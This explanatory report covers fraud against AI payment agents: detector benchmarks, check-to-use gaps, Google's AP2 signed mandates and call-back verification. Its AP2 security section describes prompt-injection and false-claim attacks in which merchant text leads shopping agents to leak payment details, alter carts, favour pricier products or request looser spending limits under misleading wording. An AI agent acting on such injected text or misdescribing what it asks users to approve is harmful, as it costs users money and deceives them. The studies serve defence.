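A company can supplement its agent's own judgement with separate software that scores each payment and holds the suspicious ones, as banks do with card purchases. *Agentic Commerce Bench*, released in September 2026 by Ankit Srivastava and Debjyoti Paul, is the most relevant test of this for agents. Both work for Gordon AI, which runs a payment service for agents and builds fraud detectors for it. Their detectors flagged payments to a substituted payee about as often as they flagged honest payments.

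### Five levels of evidence

Srivastava and Paul divide the evidence about a payment into five observation levels. Applied to the €40,000 invoice, they look like this:

| Level | Evidence available | What it would show if a criminal changed the account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's instructions and stated reasoning | A sensible decision to pay a genuine invoice |
| Wire (the payment request) | Amount, payee, timing and the agent's past spending | The new account number |
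| Settlement rail | Whether the payment went through | A successful payment |
| Counterparty | The seller's expected price, web address and payee, plus its history | The account the supplier normally uses |
| Principal (whoever the agent works for) | What the principal authorised, and the remaining budget | A manager's approval |

Software at one level can detect an attack only if the attack leaves a trace in that level's data. In the benchmark, payee substitution happens in the payment request, so the agent never sees it and its reasoning contains no sign of it. Srivastava and Paul therefore mark reasoning checks as "not applicable" to payee substitution instead of giving them a score of zero. An accounts-payable agent with a doctored invoice does see the false number, but its reasoning will still describe an ordinary payment unless the agent compares that number with an older one.

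A check that needs only the current request can safely refuse a payment when information is missing, but a check that needs a history would block every new customer if it did the same. An attacker can also shift the history gradually until the fraud looks normal.

The benchmark's detectors mainly use the first two levels. The test simulates the settlement rail and the principal but does not score them, and it only partly covers the counterparty level. That partial coverage matters for the invoice because the counterparty level is the one that would show which account the supplier normally uses.

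### Twenty kinds of fraud

The benchmark's traffic is synthetic, but Srivastava and Paul based it on Gordon's real service. They took typical prices from 1,647 operations that agents can buy, and payment behaviour, such as how often payments fail, from 1,068 settlements. They used this data to generate sessions, each a sequence of one agent's actions with its stated reasoning and payment details. The test scores each session as a whole.

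The twenty classes of fraud form four families:

- Six structural classes break a rule. They include exceeding a spending limit, payee substitution and identity mismatch.
- Four evasive classes consist of payments that each look acceptable but form a suspicious pattern, such as a large sum split into small ones.
- In six fraud classes, the seller is genuine but takes too much, for example by adding a fee for nothing.
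- Four agent classes involve the agent's reasoning or setup. One is injection compliance, in which the agent follows an injected instruction.

The benchmark deliberately includes irregularities in its honest traffic. About one honest purchase in seven costs at least 15% more than the quoted price, and a fifth of settlements fail. Each kind of fraud must also overlap with honest traffic in the feature it changes, so no simple cut-off separates the two.

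Srivastava and Paul set the alarm thresholds using only honest sessions, so they could not tune them to catch the frauds. They aimed to send at most 10% of honest sessions to review. On a fresh set of 1,821 honest sessions, the detectors flagged 6.5%. In two repetitions with newly generated traffic, they flagged 7.6% and 7.2%.

### What the detectors caught

| Type of session | Number of sessions | Flagged |
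|---|---|---|
| Identity mismatch | 31 | 100% |
| Accidental loss, such as paying twice | 533 | 99% |
| Payment over the agent's limit | 29 | 90% |
| Injection compliance | 40 | 38% |
| **Honest** | **1,821** | **6.5%** |
| **Payee substitution** | **35** | **6%** |
| Cheaper service delivered than paid for | 25 | 4% |
| Overcharging | 36 | 3% |
| Payee rotation | 27 | 0% |

The 6% for payee substitution is two sessions out of 35. Srivastava and Paul included the class in the cheaper-service row as a control that none of the five levels can detect, and the detectors did about as badly on substituted payees. The detectors flagged eight of the twenty classes no more often than honest traffic.

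In the identity-mismatch sessions, a request claims to come from one party while the authenticated identity belongs to another. The detector raises an alarm whenever the two differ. They never differ in the benchmark's honest traffic, so the detector is bound to score 100% with no false alarms. That score confirms that the check exists, but it is little evidence of how well the software would recognise a fraud that needs any interpretation.

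Injection compliance falls in between because it can leave evidence in the agent's reasoning. Checks on the reasoning caught 35% of these sessions, while checks on the payment request caught only 5%. Existing security tools did not do better. Nvidia's scanner garak recognised a well-known type of jailbreak but caught none of the attacks in the four agent classes. A language model acting as a judge caught 25% of injection compliance but wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest reasoning.

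Explicit rules also did best in a test by an American Express researcher. Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, simulated 1,422 purchasing agents and five types of attack, none of which was payee substitution. The software rejected every payment outside an agent's permitted scope, but it approved 27% of payments by agents that an attacker had taken over, because their credentials were still valid. It held up only 1.03% of legitimate payments.

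Results were much better on an earlier version of Gordon's own benchmark. Gordon's *acb-guard-session-graph-rf*, the documentation for one of the company's detectors, covers 15 attack scenarios. Gordon's full set of detectors raised no false alarms and scored 0.93 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector catches most frauds and raises few false alarms. But some of the attacks were easy to spot. In one, the attacker searched the catalogue 15 times before making a payment, while honest sessions averaged about one search.

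The newer results are more believable, partly because the frauds look more like honest traffic and partly because the results make Gordon's detectors look bad. The results could still help the company commercially, since a benchmark where much of the fraud goes undetected suggests a need for new products.

### Ten redirected payments in 10,000

Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments and criminals redirect ten of them. Treating each payment as one session, the benchmark's rates give:

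- Honest payments flagged: 9,990 × 0.065 ≈ 649
- Redirected payments flagged: 10 × 0.06 = 0.6

The company's staff would investigate about 650 alerts and, on average, find less than one fraud. The other nine or so redirected payments would go through without an alert.

False alarms are common in fraud detection, and a detector that raises many of them can still be useful if fraud is more common among the payments it flags than among all payments. Here it is slightly less common. The chance that a payment is redirected is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%, before any alert and 0.6 ÷ 649.6, or about 0.09%, after one. Staff who picked 650 payments at random would expect to find 0.65 redirected ones, slightly more than the 0.6 expected among the flagged payments.

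For any detector, an alert multiplies the odds of fraud by the share of frauds flagged divided by the share of honest payments flagged. For payee substitution this is 0.06 ÷ 0.065, or roughly 0.9. A multiplier of 1 would mean that the alert carried no information, and 35 sessions are too few to tell 0.9 from 1. For injection compliance the multiplier is 0.38 ÷ 0.065, or nearly 6, so an alert is useful evidence, although most alerts would still be false.

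Because the sample was small, the true detection rate for payee substitution could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. At 19%, the company would catch an average of 1.9 of the ten redirected payments, and about one alert in 340 would be real. That would be better than picking payments at random, but staff who dismissed about 339 legitimate payments for each fraud might well dismiss the fraud too.

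Ten frauds in 10,000 payments is also a generous assumption. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the EU's banking authority (EBA) and central bank (ECB), puts fraud at 0.002% to 0.003% of credit transfers by number. At 0.003%, a million transfers would include 30 frauds. Detectors with the benchmark's rates would flag about two of them, along with 65,000 honest transfers. The European figure covers all kinds of fraud on all kinds of credit transfer, so the rate for supplier invoices may be quite different.

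Reviewers also have limited time. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. Brazilian banks may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the transfer goes through if nobody reviews it in that time. With one simple detection rule, 52% of alerts expired unreviewed. Scheduling the same number of staff hours to match when alerts arrived cut this to 2%. Hundreds of uninformative alerts could take up the time reviewers need for better ones.

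### What a record of verified payees would add

Software could detect payee substitution with an equality test, as with identity mismatch, if it compared every payment with a list of verified accounts. Suppose that 200 of the 9,990 honest payments go to new suppliers or to suppliers that really changed banks. The comparison would flag those 200 and all ten redirected payments, so about one alert in 21 would be real, compared with about one in 1,100 using the benchmark's detectors. The figure of 200 is invented, but the improvement would be large even if the true number were several times higher.

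As when an agent compares records itself, a mismatch doesn't show whether the change is honest. A list gives no protection if it has been altered or if the account in it was false from the start. The benchmark's detectors included a registry check and still missed nearly all the substituted payees, so having a reference list is not enough, and it has to contain the right account for the supplier being paid.

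Srivastava and Paul consider the counterparty's history the largest source of evidence that their detectors don't yet use. They argue that a seller can gradually get one buyer used to overcharging, but can change an outside reference only by changing the advertised price for everyone. Similar reasoning applies to accounts, since a criminal who alters an invoice has not altered the buyer's records.

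Pix already gives banks a shared record of this kind. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, the payer's bank queries a central directory before a transfer and receives the destination account's age, its recent payment history and any fraud markers from other banks. A €40,000 payment to a long-established supplier would look suspicious if the account had been opened last week. But a supplier that has just changed banks may also have a new account, and a criminal may use an old one that nobody has reported. The directory also doesn't show whether this supplier has used the account before, which the buyer's list does.

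### From less than a cent to €40,000

The median payment behind the benchmark is $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running the detectors on the test traffic would cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even a $100 review would be a trivial expense on a €40,000 invoice, but the larger payment would not make the alert more informative.

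Gordon's real payments are also unusual because they came from just six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the total. Srivastava and Paul matched their prices to the service catalogue instead, to avoid reproducing one customer's habits. Gordon's payments use x402, a standard that lets an agent pay a website in digital dollars before receiving what it has bought.

The wider x402 market is also a poor model of ordinary business. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on one blockchain over 280 days, worth $44.1 million in total. They classified 21% as fictitious, such as wallets paying themselves, and another 64% as transfers within linked groups of wallets. A detector trained on such traffic would learn little about how a manufacturer pays its suppliers.

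These differences make the exact figure of 6% a poor forecast for invoices. The figure also comes from only one company's detectors, and a bank with years of data on both accounts could do better. Monthly payments to the same supplier create a history that a one-off micropayment lacks.

The underlying difficulty probably applies to any system that sees only the payment, because a redirected invoice payment has the expected amount and date. UK Finance recorded 2,092 payments by businesses in invoice and mandate scams in 2025, averaging about £13,400 each. It notes that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

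The closest test with ordinary bank payments had a similar result. In *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking*, Walusimbi and Ssentongo (2026) simulated 3,470 accounts and 13 kinds of threat. One was a redirected business payment that matched the customer's regular transfers except for a new payee. On these payments, fixed rules scored an F1 of zero and the full system scored only 0.064, although its F1 for all transaction fraud was 0.787. Walusimbi and Ssentongo plan to sell the system, so they had no reason to understate its performance.

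The full system did better, with an F1 of 0.368, when it examined online banking sessions instead of payments. Session data include logins, device changes and the addition of new payees. The data are synthetic, and the study doesn't isolate how much the added payees contributed. But the difference suggests that software has a better chance of catching the fraud when somebody changes the account details than when the payment goes out. In the invoice pipeline, that would mean watching edits to the supplier's record as well as payments.

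## Do approvals and signed payment orders prevent a late change?

An approval protects a payment only if the system executes exactly what the approver saw. Digital signatures can enforce this, and Google has built a payment protocol for agents around them. But a signature doesn't help if the details were already false when they were approved. Researchers have also shown that agents can produce validly signed orders that their users never wanted.

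### The approved payment and the executed payment

Suppose a manager approves payment P1, and the payment provider later executes payment P2. The check-to-use gap is the interval between checking something and acting on it, during which it can change. Security researchers usually call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use. The payment is safe only if two things are true:

- P2 equals P1, including the amount and the account number.
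- P1 is the payment the buyer really wanted.

In the €40,000 example, the manager might approve the payment on Friday afternoon and the provider might execute it on Monday morning. If a criminal replaces the account number in the payment order over the weekend, P2 no longer equals P1. If the criminal instead altered the invoice before the agent read it, P2 equals P1, but both are wrong because the manager approved a payment to the criminal's account.

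| What the criminal does | Does the executed payment match the approved order? | Was the approved order right? | Would a signature stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the account number in the order after approval | No | Yes | Yes, if the provider checks it |
| Changes the account number on the invoice before approval | Yes | No | No |
| Changes the supplier's stored account after approval, when the order names only the supplier | Yes, but the money goes elsewhere | Yes, but it was incomplete | No |

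Thread hijacking usually works before approval, so signed orders would do little against it.

A payment can also become wrong without any crime. For example, a company might approve a payment on Friday and return the goods over the weekend, so the approval no longer reflects what it wants on Monday.

### Agents that act on outdated information

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for check-to-use gaps between an agent's tool calls. Of 97 AgentDojo tasks, they kept the 66 that were not attack tasks and needed more than one tool call. They marked a task as vulnerable if one call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. By this standard, 56 of the 66 were vulnerable. The number is high because agents often look something up and then act on it. No attacker changed anything during these tests, so the count measures opportunities for attack rather than successful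 attacks.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures with an agent running on GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to encourage the agent to recheck information just before acting. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the agent's tool calls** for risky pairs, so that software could stop the agent and alert the user. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
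- **Fusing two tools into one operation**, so that the agent does not pause to think between them. In a simulated workplace chat, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%. If all 66 tasks ran once, that is about eight runs falling to about five, which could easily be chance. Lilienthal and Hong also don't explain why the starting figure was only 12% when 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable.

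The 95% reduction in the length of the gap, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds, is more convincing. A change that arrives at a random moment would be about 95% less likely to fall within the shorter gap. But with a fused tool, the agent cannot consider what it has just read before the action happens, so the tool's own code has to make any comparison. Fusing tools also does not shorten the weekend between the manager's approval and the payment, which is more than 100,000 times longer than 1.77 seconds.

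Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied agents that operate a web browser. A page can change while the agent is deciding what to do, and the agent then acts on a page it has not seen. The researchers define the vulnerability by comparing the page's state when the agent checks it, s_c, with its state when the agent acts, s_u. Bind(a, s) is whatever the action a refers to in state s, such as a particular button or price. The agent is vulnerable when:

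s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The state of a payment page changes when a new advertisement appears at the bottom or a new account number appears in the payment form. Only the new account number changes what happens when the agent clicks the same "Pay" button.

Jiang and colleagues tested 10 open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. The pages worked normally for people and contained no prompt injection. They changed in three ways:

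- The layout shifted, for example when a pop-up appeared where the agent was about to click.
- The data changed. In one test, a ticket's price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy, although the user had set a limit of $600.
- Something expired, such as a one-time password.

Every agent failed on at least one type of change. Agents that identified buttons from the page's code often coped with layout changes, while those that clicked on a screen position could hit the wrong button. Neither method prevented failures when data changed. A substituted account number is a data change, so clicking the right button would not protect the payment.

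The researchers' countermeasure records changes to the page while the agent plans its next action. The software checks this record just before the agent acts, and if it finds a relevant change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, though Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that software on the user's side cannot eliminate it. The method would also miss a change on the seller's server that never appears on the page, and a page that updates constantly could produce many alerts.

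### Tying execution to approval

Operating systems have long had a similar problem with files. A program would check a file by name and then open it by the same name, but between the two steps an attacker could make that name point to a different file. One remedy was for the program to keep a reference to the file it had checked instead of looking up the name again.

An approval that gives only the supplier's name has the same problem. If the manager approves "€40,000 to the machine-parts supplier" and the software looks up the account number on Monday, anyone who can edit the supplier's record before then can redirect the money. The approved order needs to contain the account number.

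Software can then fix the order's contents with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing even one digit of the data produces a different hash. A secure approval could work like this:

1. The approval screen shows the manager the supplier, amount, account number and invoice number.
2. The software calculates a hash of those details, and the manager signs it with a private key that nobody else holds.
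3. Before paying, the provider calculates the hash of the order it is about to execute and compares it with the signed one.
4. If the two differ, the provider refuses the payment and asks for a new approval.

Checking the signature before payment would catch a changed account number, whether the criminal replaced it a minute or a weekend after approval. The provider also has to record which orders it has paid, or a criminal could resubmit a valid order and have it paid twice. An expiry date limits how long an old approval remains usable. Honest corrections take longer, because any change to the order requires a new signature.

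A reviewer can approve a software release in the same way, by signing a hash of the files instead of approving a version number. The release process can then reject any files that changed after the review.

All of this relies on the screen showing the manager the signed details themselves, not an agent's summary of them.

### How Google's Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases made by agents. The current version, 0.2, from April 2026, adds support for purchases that an agent completes while its user is away. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, this should keep AP2 independent of any one platform. A FIDO Alliance working group chaired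 by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as one of the starting points for a payment standard, so AP2's details may change.

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles, and one company can play several of them:

- The **shopping agent** finds products, assembles the order and makes the purchase.
- The **merchant** supplies the goods and sets the price.
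- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the user's payment details for a purchase.
- The **merchant payment processor** processes the payment.
- The **trusted surface** is a screen on which the user reviews and approves the purchase. It must not run on a language model.

AP2 treats any agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker, so it requires conventional software to do all the verification, even when an agent has the role responsible for that verification.

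Mandates are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and the merchant verifies it. A Payment Mandate names the payee, amount and payment method, and the credential provider, payment processor and any card network involved verify it. Both mandates contain a hash of the same merchant-signed order, so neither is valid for a different order.

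When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The user asks for a product, and the shopping agent assembles a cart with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the finished order, including the items and the price.
3. The shopping agent chooses one of the user's payment methods and prepares both mandates.
4. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. It then signs them with the user's key, or with the key of a trusted company that provides the agent.
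5. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a token, which lets the merchant collect this particular payment.
6. The shopping agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the order has not changed.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and processes the payment. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

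A user who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance. These set limits, such as acceptable products, permitted merchants and a maximum price, and name the agent's key so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider check the closed mandates against the user's limits. A merchant that is unsure about the order can require the user to return and confirm it.

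These checks expose several kinds of late change:

| Late change | Why verification fails |
|---|---|
| The merchant raises the price after the user signs | The new order has a different hash |
| Somebody edits the payee or amount in the Payment Mandate | The signature no longer matches the contents |
| Somebody attaches the Payment Mandate to another order | The hash in the mandate belongs to the original order |
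| The agent spends more than an absent user allowed | The amount exceeds the limit in the open mandate |

This list doesn't include a changed bank account. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a merchant by an identifier, a name and an optional website, not by an account number. If a criminal changed the bank account behind a genuine merchant's identity, the mandate would still be valid. This matters less for card purchases, where the payment processor usually has the merchant's account details and the shopping agent never handles them. It matters more when an agent pays an invoice by bank transfer, because the agent has to obtain the account number.

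According to the documentation, the initial focus is on cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. To protect the €40,000 payment, a version for invoices would need to include the account number in the signed order.

The mandates and receipts also provide evidence for disputes. But if the payment details were already false when the buyer approved them, that evidence would show that the buyer authorised payment to the criminal's account. It could help investigators trace the mistake, but it might not help the buyer recover the money.

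### Valid signatures on unwanted purchases

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed a particular order, but it doesn't show why the agent proposed it. AP2's designers accept this limitation in their security guidance, which describes preventing prompt injection as "infeasible" and relies on signed limits to contain the damage (quoted in Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*). Three security studies published in 2026 show how an agent can go wrong before anyone signs.

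The earliest, *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026), was published in January and tested version 0.1. Its shopping agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and always received the same request, for outdoor basketball shoes. In all 10 test runs, text in a product listing made the agent rank the attacker's product first, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the request. The agent made no such mistakes in 10 ordinary runs.

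In another test by Debi and colleagues, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. None of these attacks broke AP2's signatures. But ranking a product first does not complete a purchase, and the user would still have had to approve the cart.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 more broadly. They listed 48 threats and rated eight high risk in at least one of five system setups. No complete public AP2 system existed to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

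In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. A malicious merchant's terms, combined with a weakened internal rule, led the agent to request permission to spend up to $80 with any payee. The approval screen described the extra money as headroom for checkout, and the user agreed. The agent then signed an $80 purchase of the same camera. Every signature was valid and the purchase stayed within the limits the user had signed, but those limits were looser than the user's original request.

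Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and say plainly if the agent is allowed to pay anyone. It should also reject a maximum above the user's original limit. These checks would probably have stopped the $80 purchase.

Their list also includes changes made before signing, which a signature cannot expose because it protects the order only from that moment on. An attacker might alter the order in the short gap between the user's review and the trusted surface's signature, or the screen might show one amount while the trusted surface signs another.

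Information that the signature doesn't cover can also change. In Google's reference software, the shopping agent supplies data about the risk of fraud, and nobody verifies where the data came from. Aviv and colleagues showed that a fraudster with a stolen card could falsify these data and avoid an extra identity check.

Eight outside experts rescored 25 of the threats between them and agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This is good evidence that the scoring method is consistent, but it doesn't show how often the attacks would succeed in a real deployment, especially since the scores assume no defences.

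Louck and colleagues measured success rates on Google's unmodified sample software for version 0.2, in the mode where the user is present. The attacker was a merchant who controlled the text of product descriptions.

| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate | Why AP2's signatures did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved another customer's payment details | 90% of 50 tests | It happened before any mandate existed |
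| The agent built a cart that differed from the merchant's listing | 56% of 50 tests | The parties signed the altered cart |
| The agent chose a more expensive product because of a false claim | 73.3% of 90 tests | The cart matched the listing |

The attacks on payment details and carts used injected instructions and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers refined the wording over three rounds, raising the success rates from 32% to 90% and from 14% to 56%. The higher rates therefore reflect what a persistent attacker achieved rather than a typical first attempt.

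The false claims contained no instructions. For example, a merchant might say that the cheaper product was out of stock. All 17 Google models tested were vulnerable. The 73.3% figure is for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and was the highest, while the older 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, accepting the claim 23.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the promoted product in 41.1% of tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 often checked the claim with the merchant or suggested another product, so a model can resist this attack. But AP2 doesn't control which models its users choose.

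Google's own consumer assistant was also vulnerable in a small test. When it read the most effective false claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 runs. When a user pasted the same sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight runs. A shopping agent gets most of its product information from outside sources, so it needs protection there more than in the chat.

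AP2's signed limits performed much better against redirected payments. Louck and colleagues applied the protocol's own checks to manipulated purchases from 27 models. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 payments to the wrong merchant, and a price limit rejected all 534 inflated prices. But another 597 carts with unwanted extras passed the price limit because their totals had not changed.

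However, the sample software for users who are present leaves these limits empty, and AP2's code finds no violations when the list is empty. A developer who copied the sample would have to add the limits to get this protection. For the invoice, one limit could be the buyer's list of verified accounts.

### Comparing the order with what the agent saw

Louck and colleagues also built a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It checks whether each step stays within what the user authorised and mostly ignores the merchant's wording. It has a separate check for each of their three attacks.

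A-VIP protects payment details by stopping the agent from choosing which customer's details to request. The credential provider identifies the customer from the login session and issues a single-use token for one cart and one merchant. An automated proof tool confirmed that this design prevents the leak in a small model with three users and three merchants. The proof assumes that the credential provider and the cryptography work correctly.

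A-VIP protects the cart by saving the merchant's listing when the agent displays it and comparing the signed cart with that copy. It rejects unlisted items, changed prices, excess quantities, totals that don't add up, and any payee other than the merchant that displayed the product. This check and a related one for reused mandates stopped all seven types of altered cart in the study.

Louck and colleagues report no false alarms from this comparison. They tested this directly on 68 carts that matched their listings, and the software accepted all of them. With so few carts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. False alarms may be more common in real shops, because A-VIP accepts taxes, delivery charges and discounts only if the listing or the user's authorisation covers them.

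The cart comparison cannot detect a false claim that leads the agent to a more expensive product, because the product and price are genuine. A-VIP therefore asks the user to confirm when the agent chooses a product more expensive than the cheapest suitable one. This check flagged all 68 successful attacks, but also all 16 honest requests for a premium product without a budget. It flagged none of the eight honest requests with a budget.

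Louck and colleagues write that setting a budget removes unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. This is hard to reconcile with the rule they describe, in which the agent needs no extra confirmation if the user has set a budget. A merchant could then steer the agent towards a more expensive product within that budget. The check also depends on users reading the question before they approve.

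The cart comparison would check the payment order against the €40,000 invoice that the agent read. It would catch an agent that replaced the account number while drafting the payment. But it would miss a change that a criminal made to the invoice before the agent read it, because the order and the invoice would match.

A-VIP adds about 20 milliseconds to a typical transaction. Credential providers and payment processors would both have to change their systems to protect payment details, which would slow adoption. The same researchers designed the attacks and the defence, so an independent test would be valuable.

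The researchers told Google about the leak of payment details. Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to fix it, but the fix depended on another unresolved issue. The leak still worked on the current sample software when the researchers published their results in September 2026. At that time, Google was still reviewing their separate report on false product claims.

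## How should a change be verified outside the channel it arrived in?

A signed payment order can keep an account number from changing after approval, but someone must first check that the number is right. The email thread can't confirm this if a criminal controls the supplier's mailbox, because he can send any message as the supplier. Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a channel independent of the one it arrived in. Accounts departments usually do this with a call-back, a telephone call to a number the buyer already had on file.

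### What independence requires

Suppose the machine-parts supplier's €40,000 invoice arrives with a new account number. A check can reliably expose a fraud only if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses a separate channel. A reply to the email goes to whoever controls the mailbox.
2. The buyer had the contact details before the request arrived. The phone number at the foot of a doctored invoice may be the criminal's own.
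3. The person or system that answers has the authority and knowledge to do so. A sales representative may have heard that the supplier is changing banks without knowing the new account number.
4. The answer covers the exact new details. If the supplier really is changing banks this month, "yes, we've moved" is a true answer that seems to confirm a false account number.

To meet the fourth condition, the caller can ask the supplier to read out its account number and compare it with the number on the invoice. If the caller reads out the invoice's number and asks whether it is correct, a busy person can too easily say yes.

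The second condition also applies to contact details. If anyone can change a supplier's phone number by email, the number on file may have come from a criminal. A new phone number therefore needs the same check as a new bank account.

A new supplier has no earlier contact details on file, and searching the web for those details is risky. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes how fraudsters copied the website of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley after the company went into administration and the site closed. A scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shopping questions. An agent looking for a supplier's phone number could make the same mistake. A number from a contract that the two companies negotiated in person is safer.

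### Logging in and confirming an account number

In login security, "out of band" has a narrower meaning. The 2025 edition of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* from NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for a physical device that a service can reach over a second channel, such as a phone that receives a code. The user links the device to the account in advance. NIST doesn't allow email for this purpose, partly because someone may need only a password to read it.

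This kind of login check shows that the person has the right device, but not that the bank details they enter are correct. A supplier's employee could pass the check on the buyer's portal and enter an account number from a forged internal email. A call-back can confirm the account number, but the main evidence of the speaker's identity is that they answered the supplier's phone. A cautious buyer could require both checks.

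The FBI advises people to look up a company's phone number themselves instead of using one from the message, and to verify any change in an account number. In *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape*, Khilnani of the bank Wells Fargo gives businesses the stricter advice that staff should call their known contact on the number in the company's own system instead of replying to the message. The stricter version suits a company that keeps supplier records, since a number found online could come from a copied website.

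### Second approvers, delays and name checks

Khilnani also recommends dual custody, in which one employee starts a payment or change and another approves it on a different computer. This stops one dishonest employee, or an intruder on one computer, from acting alone. It protects less against a convincing false invoice. If each employee independently missed 20% of frauds, both would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But if both judged the payment from the same forged email, the second might miss nearly all the frauds the first missed.

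A waiting period gives people time to notice a fraud. Since October 2024, UK rules have allowed banks to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Instant transfers in euros arrive within ten seconds, so a company that wants its own delay has to hold the order before sending it. A delay doesn't verify the change by itself, but it is more useful if the buyer's software also notifies the supplier at its old contact details, so that the supplier can object if it didn't request the change.

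Banks can also compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. This check is called Confirmation of Payee in the UK and Verification of Payee in the EU. The payer learns whether the names match, nearly match or don't match, and can usually still make the payment. Britain's largest banks introduced the check in 2020. Banks in the euro area have had to offer it free since October 2025, for both ordinary and instant euro transfers.

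Name-checking works best in a case like the €40,000 invoice, where only the account number is false. The agent enters the supplier's name, and the bank reports that it doesn't match the name on the criminal's account. The check is weaker if the criminal has an account under a similar company name, or if the forged email explains the difference, perhaps by saying that a finance company now collects the supplier's payments. EU rules also let business customers opt out of the check when they submit many payments together, so a company that pays its invoices in batches may never see a warning. If an agent can dismiss the warning itself, a plausible explanation in the invoice could be enough to get the payment through.

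There is little evidence on how well these measures work. UK losses from invoice and mandate scams have fallen by 40% since 2020, the year the largest banks introduced name-checking, but banks made other changes in those years too. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026) describes 15 widely used anti-fraud measures for governments starting to build a national response. It does not assess how well each one works, partly because success depends on conditions that vary greatly between countries.

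### Fideuram: three channels, all false

In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, requesting urgent help with an overseas transaction. Next, somebody phoned him posing as a senior partner of a well-known law firm. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the fraudsters had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. The chairman told his finance department to arrange the transfers, and about €95 million left the bank.

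Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) adds that the chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised his voice. The chairman then received emails, apparently from the law firm, that named the companies and accounts to pay. He had heard about the deal by WhatsApp, telephone and email, but the fraudsters controlled all three conversations.

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), published on a little-known website, gives more detail from a Milan court's seizure decree. In this account, the WhatsApp message came from a different number from the one the chairman had for the chief executive. The fraudsters also messaged the head of finance and treasury, posing as a chief executive, and told him to expect an urgent, confidential request from the chairman. When the request came, it seemed to confirm what he had already heard. Two senior people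 at Fideuram were involved in the payments, but the fraudsters had prepared both of them.

Williams gives this timeline:

- **23 February:** The first message arrived, and €4.98 million went to a company's account in Portugal the same day.
- **24 February:** Six more transfers went to other Portuguese companies.
- **25 February:** Four transfers totalling €42.565 million went to Hong Kong. The Portuguese bank that had received the first transfer warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious.

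Fideuram recovered the Hong Kong money, and the Portuguese bank still held €13.1 million, which the authorities blocked. That leaves about €39.5 million missing, though Reuters' sources put the figure at about €36 million. Those sources also credit Fideuram with detecting the irregularities, whereas Williams credits the Portuguese bank.

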